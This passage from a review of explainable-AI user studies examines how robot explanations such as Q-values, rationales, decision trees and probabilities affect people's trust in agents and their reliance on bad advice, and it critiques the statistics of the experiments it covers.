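The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but still judged the robot that showed numbers more intelligent. In their written reasons, they took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm that they could decode or use to repair the robot later. One student wrote that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". All three robots used the same algorithm, so the numbers were no reason to think that one of them was smarter. The students' faith in the numbers had some basis, though, since a few of them guessed correctly that the robot picked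 the action with the highest number, and labelled Q-values can help an engineer.

Some people without AI training reached a similar view for the opposite reason. They thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it. Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. But the group as a whole had more confidence in the robot that announced its moves, partly because they could check that it did what it announced. Their lack of training made them less impressed by the numbers when they judged how well the robot could do its job.

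Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the AI students were more prone to overtrust numbers. The evidence supports this for confidence and second chances, where the students ranked the numbers robot significantly higher than the other group did, but not clearly for intelligence, where the difference was not significant (p = .178). The groups also differed in more than their training, since one came from a university and the other from an online marketplace. In the 2021 Pac-Man study, a handful of people with AI training seemed to make better use of saliency maps than others did, so training can help when it teaches people to read a particular display.

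The researchers focus on the numbers, but the everyday reasons may have inflated trust more. The robots acted identically and so deserved equal confidence, but the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves. The AI students also had significantly more confidence in its ability and were more willing to give it a second chance after the same failure. A translation program wrote its sentences to resemble what a person might say while making the same move, so they did not record how the robot chose. One of them was "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!" Participants wrote that they liked the robot's personality and wanted it to succeed.

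The size of these preferences is uncertain, because participants had to rank the robots without ties, even if they correctly thought the robots were equally capable. The questions also told them to judge the robots "based on their explanations". Nobody had to choose a robot for a real mission, so the rankings show which displays impressed people but not how much they would have relied on the robots.

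*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) had used the same experiment to define a pitfall as a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers did not intend. Ehsan and Riedl had shown the numbers in good faith, as a comparison for the other two robots, but a company could show them deliberately to make a poor agent look clever. They suggest asking users to consider "what if" questions about the numbers so that users think before accepting them, but they did not test whether this works.

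### Eight groups that followed bad advice about equally

People's rankings and ratings of agents would matter less if they followed the agents they liked best only when the advice was good. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether they do. The 286 online participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered a common-sense question about each, such as which season would suit a hiker who likes cool weather and is allergic to spring flowers. A virtual agent suggested one of four answers. On five of the 14 main questions, it suggested a wrong answer and gave an explanation supporting it. After each question, participants saw the right answer and their running score.

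The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and randomly assigned participants to one of seven kinds of explanation or none. At the end, participants rated how well they could understand and use the explanations (on a scale from 30 to 210) and how much they trusted the agent (from 12 to 84).

| What came with the suggestion | Rated explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar past cases with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
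| The second-likeliest answer, and what would have made it right | 177 | 64.7 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant detail | 170 | 63.5 |
| Nothing | 158 | 63.1 |
| A relevance score for each detail | 167 | 61.8 |
| A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |
| A decision tree with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| The percentage of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 60.5 |

Trust did not differ significantly between any two kinds of explanation, and people who received no explanation fell in the middle. The groups also did not differ significantly in accuracy, time taken, or how often they followed right or wrong suggestions, so the study found no evidence that explanations protected people from bad advice or made them more gullible. The paper does not break down the rate of following wrong suggestions by kind of explanation.

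However, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 36 people per group and five wrong suggestions per person, a rough calculation suggests that it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. In the experiment with the made-up model Theta, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than five points, and Silva and colleagues would probably not have noticed a rise of that size. Their participants also believed that a different agent was advising them on each question, so they could not learn how far to trust any one agent.

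People's opinions of the explanations were only weakly related to how much the explanations helped. Participants who found them more explainable trusted the agent more (a correlation of .56), but they answered hardly any more questions correctly (.15). Wording alone could change an opinion. People who read that 85% of experts had agreed on an answer felt they understood the agent's reasoning much better than people who saw a table of probabilities containing the same figure. Apart from mentioning experts, the sentence gave no more reason to believe the answer.

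After each question, participants also rated how much they agreed with the agent's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people shown decision trees tended to agree slightly (10.76 on a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement), while people shown relevance scores (−13.71) or the short sentences (−13.51) tended to disagree. Both differences were statistically significant, but the analysis overstates the evidence by treating each person's five or so answers as independent.

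Since people with decision trees did not follow wrong advice significantly more often, Silva and colleagues suggest that people may accept a suggestion they disagree with. The averages can't establish this, because the people who disagreed may not be the ones who followed the advice. Stated agreement and following were in fact correlated (.41). Silva and colleagues also warn that several kinds of explanation "may yield increased reliance", but the results on following do not support this.

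### Matching the explanation to the person

If people differ, an agent could give each person the kind of explanation that suits them, but it is hard to decide what "suits" means. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, the car's assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture with highlighted regions. About 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Participants learned beforehand how to recognise the bad explanations, which mentioned an irrelevant factor such as the weather.

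In the first of two studies, 30 people ranked sentences well above the other two kinds of explanation and made fewer mistakes with them. This conflicts with the highway study, in which trees beat text, but the tasks were different. Spotting an irrelevant word is probably easier in a sentence than in a tree. Predicting a car's next moves means following the rules to an outcome, which a tree lays out. Preference and performance agreed for the group as a whole, but often not for individual participants.

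In the second study, they built an assistant that learned which kind of explanation each person liked and which kind helped that person avoid mistakes. People made fewer mistakes with an assistant that balanced the two than with one that followed only their preferences or one that picked explanations at random (p < .05). According to Tambwekar and Gombolay's summary, people also accepted wrong advice less often with the balanced version than with the one that followed their preferences. Giving people the explanations they ask for can therefore lead to more overtrust than necessary.

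Skill at the task itself may matter as much as technical training. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used a Minecraft task in which a person builds a house with a robot that gathers materials. The screen showed the robot's current choice as a short phrase, as a full decision tree, or not at all. In the first experiment, 48 people only watched, and explanations improved their understanding of the robot's decisions. In the second, people played. Novices worked better with explanations, though the more detailed ones could overload them, while experts did worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues think the experts lost more by looking away from the game than they gained from knowing the robot's plans.

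These experts may have needed no help, while the AI students were drawn to numbers that could not help them, so "expertise" is too broad a basis for choosing what to show someone. The convoy operators who scored high on complacency also seemed to benefit less than others from being given a reason, regardless of what they knew about computers. There is still little evidence for any rule that matches explanations to people. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier findings that gender and education affected people's trust and the explanations they preferred, but describes the understanding of such links as limited. None of the experiments here gave people with different backgrounds both a good agent and a poor one, so they cannot show whose trust an explanation calibrates and whose it only raises.
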